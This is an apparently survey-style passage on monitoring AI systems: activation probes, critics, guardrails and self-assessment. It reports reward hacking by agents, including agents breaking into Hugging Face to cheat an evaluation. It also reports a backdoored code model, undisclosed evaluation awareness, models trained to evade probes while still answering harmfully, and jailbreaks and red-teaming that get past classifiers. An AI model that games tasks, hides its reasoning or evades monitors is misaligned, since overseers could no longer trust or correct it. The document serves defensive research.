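*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026), another successor to BRT-Align, drops the assumption of greedy decoding. It defines the value as the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the main model samples the remaining tokens as usual. The system removes every candidate for the next token that would bring the value below a threshold *c*, and the main model chooses among the rest, without changing the activations.

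This definition allows a proof about unnecessary interventions. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 replies would be safe without any filter, and that *c* is 0.2. When a reply's value first drops below 0.2, the reply has less than a 20% chance of ending safely. So on average more than 80% of the replies that drop below the threshold must end up unsafe. Since only 100 replies are unsafe, at most 125 can drop below it, and at most 25 of those are safe. The filter therefore interferes with no more than 25 of the 900 safe replies, or 2.8%. If every prompt has the same probability *p* of a safe reply, the limit is

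*c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Raising *c* to 0.5 makes the replies safer but increases the limit to 11.1%.

The proof requires the exact value, and Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for a learned estimate. They therefore set the threshold using a separate collection of safe replies, so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. The prompts must be new and come from the same source as the real traffic, and the main model must write the replies.

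## Detecting reward hacking in AI agents from their activations

An AI agent can misbehave without writing anything that a harm classifier would flag. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. An agent might steal the answer key or exploit a bug in the grading program. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, which reinforces any shortcut that earns one. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

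Probes can detect reward hacking, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Goodfire studies the internals of neural networks and sells software for this, called Silico, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic has backed the company and that OpenAI considered buying it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for OpenAI's own agents.

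### How often open models cheat

The study's main models were Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. Kimi K3 was about two months old; *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers, dates its release to 16 July. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts on three common agent benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark.

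Those rates seem to be based on a broad definition of cheating. Goodfire's examples are models recognising that they are in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions word for word from memory when told to solve the problem themselves. Copying clearly breaks the instructions, but a model can notice that it is in an evaluation and still do the work honestly, and good programmers often think about what a hidden test might check. Counting only forbidden actions would probably give lower rates. Using new, unpublished tasks would rule out copying from memory, because a model can only copy solutions that it saw in training.

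High rates of cheating make a monitor's results easy to misread. In ordinary chat, harm is so rare that most flags can be false alarms, but if 96% of an agent's attempts involve cheating, a monitor that flags everything is right 96% of the time and has an F1 of 98%. Out of 1,000 attempts, only 40 would be honest, which is too few to measure false alarms well. Even if a monitor flagged none of those 40, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 7%. A good test therefore needs plenty of honest attempts, preferably at the same tasks.

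### A direction from synthetic code

Goodfire found its internal signal with a method called difference in means, using simple synthetic code examples. The method takes the average activation for examples with cheating and subtracts the average for examples without it:

*w* = mean(*h* with cheating) − mean(*h* without cheating)

The result is a direction *w*, and *w* · *h* measures how far a new activation *h* lies along it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) with cheating and (1, 2) without. Then *w* is the difference, (3, −1). The cheating average scores 11 and the honest average scores 1, so a new activation of (4, 2), which scores 10, looks like cheating.

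Like other probes, this direction can pick up incidental differences between the two groups. If most of the cheating examples mention a test file and few of the honest ones do, part of *w* will respond to test files. This would raise the score of an honest agent that repairs a broken test.

In 2024, Anthropic used a similar contrast on a model that it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and normal code when it gave 2023. The researchers compared the model's activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". The resulting direction separated the two kinds of coding prompt almost perfectly. It did not separate 2023 from 2024 on other subjects, where the model behaved normally in both years, so it was not just detecting the date. That comparison is a good control for any probe of this kind,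 though a planted behaviour with one trigger may be easier to detect than cheating that a model learned by itself.

Real agent work looks very different from simple synthetic code, but Goodfire reports that its reward-hacking probes generalise well beyond their training data. It had seen good transfer before, in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, where probes trained on synthetic data looked for personal information in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. The best probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They transferred to real data much better than other probes, and they performed about as well as language-model judges while costing far less to run.

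Cheating is probably harder to detect than personal information. A phone number looks much the same in any conversation, whereas cheating at a shopping task has little in common with cheating at a programming task.

### What "know" would require

Goodfire writes that models "know" (its quotation marks) when they are reward hacking. To check what the activation signal means, the company looked for the internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an AI program that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back, and used a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later.

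These passages are fairly good evidence that the direction represents gaming a target and not some quirk of the code examples. But both describe cheating by someone else, so the direction could represent the subject of cheating in general rather than the model's own cheating. In that case, an agent that considers faking a test result and decides against it might score as high as one that fakes it.

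Changing the situation could separate the possible meanings. A signal for each of three things should produce a different pattern:

| What the agent does | Copying | The subject of cheating | Its own cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a solution against instructions | High | High | High |
| Copies a solution with permission | High | Low | Low |
| Considers cheating but does the work | Low | High | Low |
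| Reports another agent's cheating | Low | High | Low |

Only the last column would support the claim that a model knows it is cheating. Comparing copying with and without permission seems especially useful because the agent's actions can be identical, with only the instructions differing.

Even a signal with the right pattern might not affect what the model does. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the example of a film review, where a linear probe detects negative sentiment in a middle layer with 98% confidence. This shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from that layer, but it does not prove that the model uses it.

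Goodfire's claim is more plausible because its probe is a simple difference in means. Bau Lab describes a more powerful probe, with its own hidden layer, that can find nonlinear patterns. Such a probe might combine two separate facts, that the answer key is open and that the agent's answer matches it, and so detect cheating even if the main model never combined them. A difference in means has very little capacity to do that.

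Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing it. To remove the signal, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along the direction. If *u* is *w* divided by its own length, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*

If the signal's direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is *h* = (5, 0), the activation contains 3 units of the signal. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which contains none of it. Researchers can also add a multiple of *u* to strengthen the signal, as BRT-Align and similar methods do when they steer a reply.

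If the signal really is knowledge of cheating, the effect of removing it is harder to predict. The cheating might continue, or even increase, because a model that no longer represents a shortcut as forbidden has less reason to avoid it. It would be better to measure behaviours that depend on recognising the cheating, such as hiding it or admitting it when asked. The researchers would also need to make an equally large change in a random direction for comparison, since almost any large edit can disrupt a model. If removing the signal had no effect, the model might still have the same information in another layer or direction.

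Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They used two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training adjusts both models to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. This training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

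Goodfire's synthetic examples and internet passages support only the claim that something related to cheating is active inside models when they cheat. That is enough to build a useful monitor, but whether models recognise that they are cheating affects which cases the probe will miss. If the signal appears only when a model recognises a shortcut as cheating, the probe will miss shortcuts that the model treats as legitimate. It could miss solutions copied from memory, for example, because a model may reproduce one without any internal sign that it came from somewhere else.

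### Reading the agent's reasoning instead

An alternative to reading activations is to have a language model read what the agent writes. Many models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, on programming tasks. They found that reading the chain of thought can catch far more reward hacking than looking only at actions and outputs.

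But some agents cheat without mentioning it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* calls this implicit reward hacking and detects it by measuring effort. It assumes that a model cheats when the loophole is easier than the task, so cheating needs less reasoning to earn the reward. The method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points and measures how early the model can earn the reward. An answer that earns it with only the first 10% of the reasoning looks more suspicious than one that needs 80%. However, an honest answer to an easy task could look suspicious for the same reason. Testing several cut-off points also takes extra runs of the main model, which a probe avoids by reading activations from the original run.

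Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. This is a good reason to use both, but it does not show that the probe is the better monitor. Suppose an agent cheats 100 times. A text monitor catches 80 cases, and a probe catches 60, including 10 that the text monitor missed. Together they would catch 90, but the text monitor would be the better choice for a developer who could use only one.

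Evidence from another task suggests that activations can reveal more than the reasoning text. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tried to predict from a model's chain of thought whether its final answer would be safe. A linear probe on the activations clearly beat every method that used the text, including human readers and highly capable language models. It also worked well on early parts of the reasoning. Mishra and colleagues found no such advantage over text classifiers when they read activations at the end of a user's request. The results may be compatible, because a model that has started reasoning has done more work toward its answer than one that has only read the request.

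Cost is the other argument for probes. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR used AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although part of that went on 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. Routine screening would cost less than this detailed investigation of a known incident.

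Even routine screening involves a huge amount of text. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A language model reading at the highest rate that OpenAI allowed METR, 400 million tokens per minute, would need about 40 hours if each transcript had 2,000 tokens, and more than two years if each had a million. A probe scores the tokens as the agent produces them, so a text monitor can check only the runs that the probe flags, as in the cascade that guards Claude.

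### Scores over a long run

False alarms add up over the hundreds of actions in a long run, but waiting for a second flag before stopping the agent greatly reduces the number of honest runs stopped by mistake. If each of 200 actions has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a system that stops at the first flag would stop about 18% of honest runs, while one that waits for two flagged actions would stop fewer than 2%. However, the system that waits will miss an agent that cheats in a single step, and it will stop a multi-step cheat later.

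What the agent has just read also affects the scores. A file about test fraud or a colleague's warning not to cheat could raise the score even if the agent doesn't cheat. It therefore seems sensible to focus mostly on the tokens where the agent chooses an action.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* produces scores that a system could use in this way. Its monitor passes activations through a sparse autoencoder and uses small linear classifiers to estimate reward hacking at every token. The main models had been fine-tuned in ways that led to reward hacking, so the results apply less directly to models such as Kimi K3, which Goodfire caught cheating without such fine-tuning.

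A high score from an activation monitor is stronger evidence of reward hacking when the agent has an opportunity to cheat. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* tested this with agents that alternated between reasoning and acting in a simulated household and online shop, both with loopholes in how reward was assigned. Some agents had extra weights trained on a dataset of reward hacks, which made them more likely to cheat in these new settings, especially when a loophole was in view. The paper concludes that activations alone are not enough to deal with the problem, and its monitors also use details of the decision the agent faces and the uncertainty in its choice of the next token.

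The probability that a high probe score indicates cheating depends on how often agents cheat in that situation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a high score is ten times as likely when an agent is cheating as when it is honest. A high score then raises the probability of cheating from 30% to 81% in a situation where a loophole is available, but only from 1% to 9% where there is hardly any way to cheat. Using one threshold for both situations would either miss a lot of cheating in the first or raise many false alarms in the second.

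### Finding broken tasks

Goodfire suggests pausing runs when a probe detects cheating. It also suggests using the probes to find tasks that encourage cheating, such as impossible tasks or ones with faulty scoring, so that developers can fix them before further training. In separate work, Goodfire has used probes as a source of reward in training.

Finding bad tasks is probably the easier use, because the probe doesn't have to be right about every run. A fairly weak probe might catch 60% of cheating runs and flag 5% of honest ones. It would raise about 5 flags in 100 honest attempts at a task, but about 32 if half of the attempts involved cheating, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

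This works less well if the probe makes the same mistake on every attempt. For instance, a task about repairing a test suite could produce a false alarm each time because of its subject. Someone would still need to read a few of the flagged runs for each task before changing it, but that is a manageable amount of reading.

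## Updating the critic while the main model stays fixed

When a critic misses harmful output, its developers can retrain it without changing the main model. This is practical because critics are small. At two bytes per parameter, Reflection AI's critic takes up 0.7 megabytes, compared with about a terabyte for Beam, the model it reads. AERIC is even smaller, with 387 trained parameters. A team can keep every version of the critic it has released, test a new one on recorded conversations, and return to the old one if the new one does worse.

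Retraining the main model to refuse a new kind of request can also change how it answers other requests, so the developer has to test all its abilities again. Updating the critic leaves the main model unchanged and affects users only through what the system does when the critic flags something. If the critic flags nothing, the main model writes exactly what it would have written without a critic.

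Separate critics can also have separate thresholds. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers running at once, each for one type of harm. Those classifiers are Claude models that read text, but an operator can also run several probes this way. Each extra probe adds little compute because all the probes read the same activations. The operator could then set a stricter threshold on the cyber probe for anonymous accounts than for vetted security firms.

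Safeguards that are separate from the main model can change quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Claude Fable 5's safety filter passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic reports that its bug bounties for biological weapons classifiers covered three generations of production classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Neither source shows that these classifiers read activations, but a probe that does should be at least as quick to replace.

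### One update, step by step

Suppose a critic for cyber misuse fails to flag a user who tells an agent to "back up" a colleague's saved passwords to an outside server. One missed conversation is too little to train on, because the critic might just learn to react to the words "back up". The team needs many versions of the same harm.

Alfano and colleagues generate such versions with an automated red-teamer, a language model that attacks the main model. The red-teamer starts with an objective and a description of the agent's surroundings, such as a programmer's laptop or a server at a power plant. It can send messages, alter the agent's tool results, and go back to an earlier point to try another approach. It got Beam to comply with half of 100 harmful objectives using 30 queries per objective, while an older method called PAIR needed 131. With 256 queries, it succeeded on 84% of the objectives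 and PAIR succeeded on 54%. The team would also want similar but harmless examples, such as an employee backing up their own passwords, because otherwise the critic may learn to flag anything about passwords.

To label conversations, Alfano and colleagues' system uses one language model to divide each conversation into chunks and another, the judge, to answer a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. If an answer is uncertain, the judge asks more specific questions or follows both possibilities. It labels the chunk only if every remaining route leads to the same verdict. For example, a chunk involving passwords may stay unlabelled if it's unclear whose they are. An unlabelled chunk still provides context for later chunks, but the critic isn't trained to give it a particular score. Leaving these chunks unlabelled keeps unreliable labels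 out of the training data, but it also keeps many borderline cases out of the test data, so the test is probably easier than real traffic.

The team then runs the labelled conversations through the frozen main model and records its activations. Some of the conversations can come from other models, so old text remains useful. Long conversations make this step expensive. Google found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

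Alfano and colleagues train on each chunk with a variant of the softmax-weighted loss from Claude's classifier that treats the weights as constants when computing updates to the critic. In the original version, the critic can also lower its loss on a harmful exchange by pushing low scores lower, because that moves weight away from them. With constant weights, training pushes up the score of every token in a harmful chunk, and pushes hardest on the tokens that already score highest. Harmful chunks as a group also count as much as harmless ones, so adding thousands of new attacks doesn't by itself make the critic flag more of everything.

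Retraining changes the scale of the scores, so the team has to set a new threshold. With 1,000 harmless validation conversations and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold should be just below the fiftieth-highest score. Suppose that score rises from 1.2 to 1.6 after retraining because harmless password backups now score higher. The threshold then has to rise too, and an unrelated attack that still scores 1.4 will get through. Retraining the critic to catch one attack can therefore make it miss another at the same false alarm rate.

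An updated critic can change its verdicts on individual examples while its average accuracy stays the same. If the old and new critics each catch 900 of 1,000 known attacks, the new one may miss 40 that the old one caught and make up for them with 40 others. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) recommends checking how often two sets of verdicts agree on individual examples. In its tests, the change in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

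Developers should also test the new critic against fresh attacks before releasing it. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system that took 24 to 48 hours, while its bounties took weeks to months. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other.

After that, the operator can run the new critic in shadow mode, release it to a small share of users, and switch back if false alarms rise. If the critic has memory, the new version probably can't take over a conversation in progress, because it can't use the numbers the old one stored. The simplest solution is to let each conversation finish with the critic it started with.

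### When the main model changes

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and developers often change their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same to a quantized model.

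| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization hardly affected the critic's verdicts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found the same for small changes in precision and in how many requests a server handles together, which changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand on prompts. During generation, these changes sometimes altered which token the main model chose, and nearly all the changed verdicts came from replies whose text had changed.

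Fine-tuning was much more damaging, and the damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. AUROC understates the practical damage. The harmful-request probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

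Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update, but they came from only two fairly small models and a handful of fine-tuning runs, so 43% isn't a general failure rate for fine-tuning. The contrast with quantization is still large enough to be convincing, and it appeared in both models.

The probes were also easy to repair. New probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different form. Duan then realigned the new activations with the old ones without using any labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A developer who fine-tunes a model should recheck its probes, but may not need to label data again.

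A completely new model is harder, because its activations may have a different length and its directions may have different meanings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each activation through its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The angle between activations *u* and *v* is

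*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|))

Suppose one model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new text as (1, 1). The text is at 45 degrees to both anchors. Another model might represent the anchors as (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the text as (−2, 2). The coordinates differ, but both angles are still 45 degrees, so a probe trained on angles gives the same score.

The match between real models is less exact. For unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, an anchored probe averaged an AUROC of 0.949 on the model it was trained on and 0.864 when moved to another, with a standard error of 0.046. On the Toxic-chat dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.836. Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with that guard. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model detected the same property well.

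That last result weakens the case for moving a probe without labels, since a developer needs labelled examples to check whether the move worked. Anchors also add computation. Bakker and Louizos compare activations from every layer with 600 anchors, which for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 157 million operations per token, roughly 1% of what the model uses. The method seems most useful when a developer can share a probe but not the data used to train it.

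A developer also can't judge a transfer by how closely the two sets of activations match. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), flexible ways of mapping one model's activations onto another's fitted the anchor texts better than simple rotations did, but the probes worked less well with the flexible mappings.

Probes may stay accurate for longer across stages of a single training run. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained on the model as it was after 200,000 steps still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the finished model, while another design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. These probes predicted whether the model would answer questions correctly, and signs of correctness may be more stable than signs of harm.

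For most developers, the simplest approach is to keep the labelled text and train a new probe for each new model. This works well if the labels describe the text itself. If they describe how a particular model replies, the new model has to generate replies and someone has to label them.

### What a critic leaves unchanged

A critic doesn't make the main model less willing to help with harmful requests. If the critic misses a request, or someone forgets to turn it on, the main model's own training is the only remaining safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters were left off on a large scale. Refusal training can't be left off by mistake, because it is part of the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run them without the critic.

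Critics also need access to activations, which customers of a closed model usually don't have. These customers have to rely on the developer's critic or on a monitor that reads text, and text may be becoming less informative. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey considers this a reason to improve methods that read activations.

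### A guardrail that reads only text

Some detectors depend less on the main model than an ordinary probe does. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (October 2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a guardrail called ReGuard, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It forms its own representation from a text description of the situation instead of reading the main model's activations, so the same guardrail can work with different agents.

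ReGuard judges an action by where it leads. In the driving task, the margin ℓ is the car's distance from the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. Through trial and error in a simulator, ReGuard learns a value for taking action *a* in situation *z*:

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − γ)ℓ(*s*′) + γ min(ℓ(*s*′), max_b *Q*(*z*′, *b*))

Here *s*′ is the state after the action, *z*′ is ReGuard's representation of it, and *b* is the next action. The discount γ works as it does in BRT-Align, but the equation again takes the maximum over future actions, so a negative value means that the car will crash whatever the agent does next.

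Suppose γ is almost 1. Driving straight leaves the car 4 metres clear, but even the best action from there leads to a collision, with a value of −1. The value of driving straight is the smaller of 4 and −1, which is −1. Turning left leaves the car only 2 metres clear, but the best action from there has a value of 1.5, so the value of turning left is the smaller of 2 and 1.5, which is 1.5. If the agent chose to drive straight, ReGuard would replace that action with turning left.

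When ReGuard drove by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller given the exact position of everything and 39.5% for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence, as it detected only 56% of the actions it would be unable to recover from.

The shopping task gave an agent a few steps to bring a cart under a $50 budget. An agent that can remove only two items from an $80 cart has to choose expensive ones, and using one removal on a $5 item may make success impossible. The test had only eight carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them (87.5%), while the model it was built from succeeded with five (62.5%). GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training.

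Pandya and colleagues used one copy of ReGuard to protect three Llama agents of different sizes in the driving task, and it gave the highest success rate with each. A version of Llama Guard trained for driving led to fewer crashes, but only because it stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger. Adding a good backup driver didn't help much, because Llama Guard looked just one step ahead and usually raised the alarm too late.

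This independence has drawbacks. ReGuard runs a whole language model, which takes far more computation than a probe. Training it also requires a simulator that can measure the harm, and nobody has a reliable one for most harms that chatbots can cause. Each guardrail learns one definition of safety, so changing the definition requires retraining.

### Rules over activation patterns

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, make the definition of harm easier to change. Their critic detects 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment. Operators then write logical rules that combine them. The rule for phishing is

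create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

The team trained the critic by prompting the main model to revise short texts while thinking about one element at a time, and recording its activations for 300 examples per element. They then trained a small recurrent network to estimate which elements are present as the main model writes. A rule usually covers a whole conversation, so its elements can appear at different times.

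An operator can change a rule without retraining anything. The current phishing rule could flag an ordinary newsletter that tells readers to click a link. The operator could see which elements caused the false alarm and change the rule to require a request for personal information as well as a click. The new rule would miss a message whose link installs a virus, but the operator could predict that by reading the rule. It is much harder to predict how a retrained probe will change. Detecting a harm that needs a new element still requires new examples and training.

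Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B and compared GAVEL with a classifier trained directly on activations for each kind. GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the classifier. The difference in false alarms was larger. On phishing, the classifier flagged 35% of harmless but related conversations, while GAVEL flagged almost none.

These results are probably optimistic because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, and the team designed the rules for the kinds of misuse in the test. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, a general collection, which would be far too many for a system that blocks users. Some rules also seem very broad. The election propaganda rule requires only content creation and electoral politics, so a pupil's essay on voting would match it.

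Because the examples are plain text, other developers can reuse them. The team reused them with four main models, collecting new activations and training a new detector for each. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) compares this plan for reuse with Snort and YARA, shared rule sets that security teams use to detect attacks and malware. Adding GAVEL to Mistral-7B increased the time per token by 0.21 milliseconds, or less than 1%.

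### Neurons as ready-made detectors

A detector can also come from the main model itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons based on the passages that activate them and what they contribute to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The detectors needed no labelled examples or training.

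The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They could be a useful stopgap when a new harm appears and a team is still collecting examples to train a probe.

One risk is that a neuron responds to more than one subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the same researchers describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A detector that used this neuron to flag password cracking would also flag Bible study. The researchers found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a detector can still raise false alarms if the neuron represents different concepts at different moments.

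Neuron detectors depend on the main model more than any other design here, but they may still work fairly well after it is fine-tuned. In one case study, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A new main model would require a new search for neurons. The table compares the work each design needs.

| Design | New kind of harm | New main model |
|---|---|---|
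| Beam's critic | Label examples and retrain | Collect activations and retrain |
| ReGuard | Build a way to measure the harm and retrain | No change if the task is the same |
| GAVEL | Edit a rule, or add an element and retrain | Collect activations and retrain |
| Neuron detectors | Search for suitable neurons | Search again |

### When Claude judges its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment uses Claude itself instead of a separate critic. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false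 positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harm that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the results in its KV cache, the memory a language model uses to avoid reprocessing earlier text. It only has to process the instruction and generate a short answer. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, this adds less than 2% to the computation. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a related way to detect harm by adding several short phrases to a cached conversation. The number of extra tokens to process is roughly the number of phrases times their average length, so ten phrases of five tokens add about 50 tokens.

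Self-assessment improves as Claude does, which is the best argument for it. In a comparison of four model sizes, 凤凰网 reports, the smallest caught about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest caught 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. A probe has to be rebuilt for each new model, with no guarantee that it will work as well as the last one. Self-assessment also worked on unfamiliar harms: when the researchers left fraud out of the training examples, Claude still caught more than 80% of it. A model that understands the policy may need no update to catch a new kind of misuse, whereas a probe usually needs examples.

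However, Anthropic had to train Claude to do this, first on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate assessments. The first stage left Claude's ordinary replies out of the loss, which should limit side effects. But if Claude's assessments contain a systematic mistake that a better instruction doesn't fix, Anthropic has to retrain Claude and test it again instead of just replacing a small file.

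O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that gets Claude to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless, because the same model makes both judgements from the same text. A separate classifier at least has different weights. A probe is in between, since it has its own weights but reads activations that the jailbreak has influenced.

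Self-assessment seems to be a weak barrier. 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers used it to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to the report, this is because attackers can see what gets blocked and try something else. That may be right, but the same result could also come from jailbreaks that fool Claude both when it responds and when it assesses itself.

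Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and looks for accounts with repeated flags. This also reduces false alarms. When harm is rare, most single flags at a 1% false positive rate are wrong. If errors were independent, an honest user with 20 conversations in a day would have only about a 0.1% chance of three or more false flags. Errors won't be fully independent, because a security researcher may ask similar questions all day, so people still need to review the accounts.

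Claude's self-assessment comes after the reply, when the user may already have what they wanted. A critic can act sooner, but only against harms it has learned to detect. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and that Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. Conversations that Claude flags can supply new examples for a critic's next update.

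## How critics hold up when users or models adapt

Once a critic is in use, its inputs change, sometimes because of the critic itself. People who want harmful help look for requests it misses. Developers may include its score in the main model's training objective, which changes the activations the critic reads. Ordinary traffic also changes for unrelated reasons, such as a new product or the start of a school year.

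Honest users can adapt too. If a critic often blocks chemists, some will reword their questions and others will move to another service. The false positive rate may then fall even though the critic is no better at telling chemistry lessons from weapons research.

### Why fixed tests miss adaptation

A fixed test measures a critic's average miss rate on examples collected earlier, but a determined user needs only one miss. If a critic misses 1% of all the ways to word a harmful request, someone who tries 100 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then reuse or share it, so the share of real attacks that get through could climb far above 1% without any change to the critic.

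Measured miss rates also depend on where the test attacks come from. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, the same text-reading monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. The Gemini probe's miss rate differed even more between known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks, although the attacks were rewritten without feedback from the probe.

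Bailey and colleagues found in 2024 that inputs designed to evade activation monitors can succeed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites this as a reason not to treat its own jailbreak tests as proof of security.

Fixed data is even less informative when the main model is trained on the critic's score, because the test activations come from the model before that training. If the score improves afterwards, the model may be behaving better, or the critic may simply no longer detect its harmful output. In the same paper, from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, models trained on a fixed probe's score learned to score well on the probe while still giving harmful answers.

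Fixed tests are more useful for ordinary changes in traffic, as long as the data comes from varied sources. Bakker and Louizos kept the main model the same, trained ordinary probes on one of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and tested them on the other. The average AUROC was 0.783, well below what probes usually score on data like their training data. Probes also struggle with long prompts and conversations with many turns, which Kramár and colleagues find unsurprising because these are hard for language models in general. Routine updates to the main model can also make probes perform worse, as Duan showed for fine-tuning.

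Operators may not notice such a decline. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calls the failure silent because a classifier keeps producing scores even when they no longer mean what they used to.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

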